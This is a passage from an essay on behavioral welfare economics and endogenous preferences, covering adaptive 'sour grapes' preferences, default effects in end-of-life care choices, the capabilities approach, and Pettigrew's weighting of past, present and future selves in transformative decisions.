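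Some of the remaining choices may still conflict. Bernheim calls one option unambiguously better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If someone will sell an object for $3 or for $5 depending on how she is asked, and neither version of the question misleads her, then owning it is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to her. This range goes no further than her choices justify, but it may be too wide to be useful. In the keyboard experiment, students with high identity numbers offered over three times as much as those with low ones. If one person's valuation could vary that much, we could rarely use the criterion to decide what she should pay.

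Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, objects that direct judgments are rare, since even apples are mostly a means to something else. He also points out that people must predict how they will feel, which takes more than knowing how they feel now. For example, a keen meat-eater may come to love salad and despise meat. Sunstein proposes that regulators start by assuming that informed and unbiased choices are good for the chooser, but drop the assumption where such choices clearly make people's lives worse. Critics of paternalism will ask who decides that a life is going worse.

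The 2026 article that describes Ljubljana combines the two approaches. Suppose a government is considering making everyone buy an energy-saving appliance that is equally likely to save its owner €1,500 or cost her €1,000. The appliance is worth −€250 to her if she counts losses double, and €250 if she counts gains and losses equally. She may count losses double while the purchase is optional, but weigh them equally with gains once it has become normal. The article treats her preference as the whole range between the two figures. Other evidence about welfare can help to place the policy within that range but can never justify a figure outside it. This limits paternalism, but the more a policy changes people's preferences, the wider the range becomes and the more the assessment depends on the other evidence.

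### Preferences about preferences

We could also judge welfare by people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about what to prefer. If a smoker wishes she didn't want cigarettes, it seems reasonable to side with that wish. Mattauch and Hepburn doubt that this works for large policies. Many people have no view about which transport tastes they should have, or don't realise that their city is shaping them. We also can't ask people who are not yet born how they would like to be influenced. Even the views we can collect may come from the institutions we are trying to judge. For example, someone raised among drivers may be proud of being one.

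In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) raise the same problem for AI systems that influence what their users want. They require, among other things, that users endorse the changes on reflection, so they must answer the same objection.

### Opportunity and informed agreement

Sugden suggests leaving preferences out of the welfare standard altogether. In a 2004 paper he argued that people benefit from having more opportunities, whether or not their choices are consistent. If a new tram line opens and the roads stay as they were, residents can do everything they could do before and more, so by this standard they benefit, and nobody has to predict what they will want.

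This works only when one set of opportunities contains the other. If the planner has to tear up a road to lay the tram line, each plan offers journeys that the other does not, and it is hard to say which set is larger without asking how much people value the journeys. Extra options can also be unwelcome. Someone trying to stop gambling may prefer a town with no casino.

In *Evolving Preferences and Welfare Economics* (2014), Viktor Vanberg defends a contractarian approach, which judges rules and institutions by whether people voluntarily agree to them. He accepts that preferences change, but says people can only choose with the ones they have at the time. Economists can help by giving them better information, including about what they may want later.

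In 2023 Malte Dold challenged the idea that information is enough. He cited an experiment by Scott Halpern and colleagues in which seriously ill patients chose between care aimed at comfort and care aimed at prolonging life. When the form had comfort care already ticked, 77% chose it, compared with 66% when nothing was ticked and 43% when life extension was ticked. The researchers then told the patients that the ticked box had been selected at random, explained how this could affect choices, and let them change their choices, but only two of 132 did.

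The result shows that a voluntary and informed choice can still depend on something arbitrary. The form may not have given patients a preference, however. Some may have thought the two kinds of care about equally good, and some may have wanted to be done with a painful subject. Dold concludes that people also need to be able to examine their preferences and decide whether to keep them, an ability that schools, families and the media can encourage. But someone has to decide what schools teach, and the lessons will shape pupils' preferences as well as their ability to question them.

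### Sour grapes

In a fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to ask why satisfying people's wants should count as success if those wants have shrunk to fit what is available. A government that closes a university to women might seem to have done no harm once women stop wanting to go.

Elster did not object to every change of this kind. A woman who can't afford to travel may set out to enjoy walking near home, and succeed. Elster called this character planning. She chose the change and knows why, whereas the fox's preference changes without any decision, to relieve frustration. He also thought that adaptation usually makes people think less of what they can't have, while deliberate change tends to make them think more of what they can.

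Elster also separated adaptation from learning. If the woman becomes rich, comes to love travel, then loses her money and her interest in travel, her preferences are adapting to her wealth. If she had learned something about travel, she should still know it after becoming poor. Von Weizsäcker's definition includes sour grapes along with ordinary habits, and he thinks such preferences make welfare economics possible, while Elster considers them a reason to distrust it.

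Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and the position of women. Sen cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Sen saw little reason to think the widows were healthier, and argued that people in long-term deprivation may learn to complain less and hope for less. The survey measured self-reported health, not preferences, so the widows may have wanted better health as much as anyone and seen no point in saying so.

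Nussbaum described malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and did not think of their condition as unhealthy. After a government programme taught them about their rights and their health, they began to demand clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. This looks at least partly like learning, because the women may always have wanted to be healthy and only later found out that they weren't.

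Sen and Nussbaum both conclude that governments should look at people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life. Nussbaum gives a list of central capabilities that every society should guarantee, while Sen leaves the choice to public discussion. Mattauch and Hepburn object that a government with a limited budget still has to weigh one capability against another. People's own valuations may have adapted too, but using any others would impose someone else's idea of a good life.

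Measuring happiness may not avoid the problem. Mattauch and Hepburn point out that a government that aims to increase happiness can treat changing preferences as just another effect of its policies. But *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026) notes that institutions may also shape the aspirations by which people judge their lives. Someone who has stopped hoping for much may therefore report being satisfied.

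Other philosophers have replied that discounting adapted preferences disrespects the people who hold them. Uma Narayan argued in 2002 that women who kept to veiling and seclusion in a strict Sufi community in Delhi often knew exactly what they were giving up, and accepted it in return for security and standing in their families. They had chosen the best of their bad options, and an outsider who called their preferences distorted would misunderstand their thinking as well as disrespect them. Serene Khader argued in 2011 that when preferences seem to have adapted to deprivation, this is a reason to involve people in deciding what should change rather than to decide for them.

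This reply is a convincing argument against overriding people's choices, but a weaker one against offering them more options. If the women of Andhra Pradesh get clean water, they can still drink from the old well. Nussbaum generally wants governments to secure capabilities for adults without requiring adults to use them. The hard cases are policies that must remove one option to provide another, and those that shape children before they have settled preferences to respect.

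### One life with several sets of values

Individuals face a version of the planner's problem in their own lives. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that we can't make some large decisions by imagining each outcome and asking how much we would value it. A woman who has never had a child cannot know what having one will be like for her, and it may change what she cares about. Parents can tell her that they are glad they had children, but their experience has changed their preferences too, as in the first table. Paul suggests that she choose partly by asking whether she wants to discover what that life is like and who she would become. This doesn't much help someone who is equally curious about both lives.

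Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), treats the decision as one for a group made up of the person's past, present and future selves. She should take a weighted average of the values they give each option. Suppose, ignoring her past selves, that she expects these values:

| Self | Having a child | Remaining childless |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 4 | 6 |
| Future, if she has a child | 9 | 2 |
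| Future, if she remains childless | 3 | 6 |

For each option, she averages the value she assigns it now with the value the future self it would produce would assign it. With equal weights, having a child scores 6.5 and remaining childless scores 6, so she should have the child even though she would now rather not. If she gives her present self more than 60% of the weight, she should remain childless. Pettigrew thinks rationality leaves people a good deal of freedom in setting these weights. He also gives past selves some weight, particularly if they made sacrifices from which the person still benefits.

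As with chosen worldviews, the answer depends on how we compare one self's numbers with another's. If we add 3 to both of the childless future self's values, that self's choices stay the same, but remaining childless now scores 7.5 with equal weights, and it scores higher than having a child whenever the present self has any weight. Pettigrew accepts that his method needs such comparisons and argues that we can often make them. That is plausible when someone can remember how much she cared about things at 20, but the comparison is harder for values she has never held, which matter most in Paul's examples.

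A planner who averaged the scores for roads and trams would need the same comparisons and also have to justify the weights to other people. The woman can decide how much her future self should count because she will live with the result, but present residents who give themselves most of the weight are deciding for people they may never have met.
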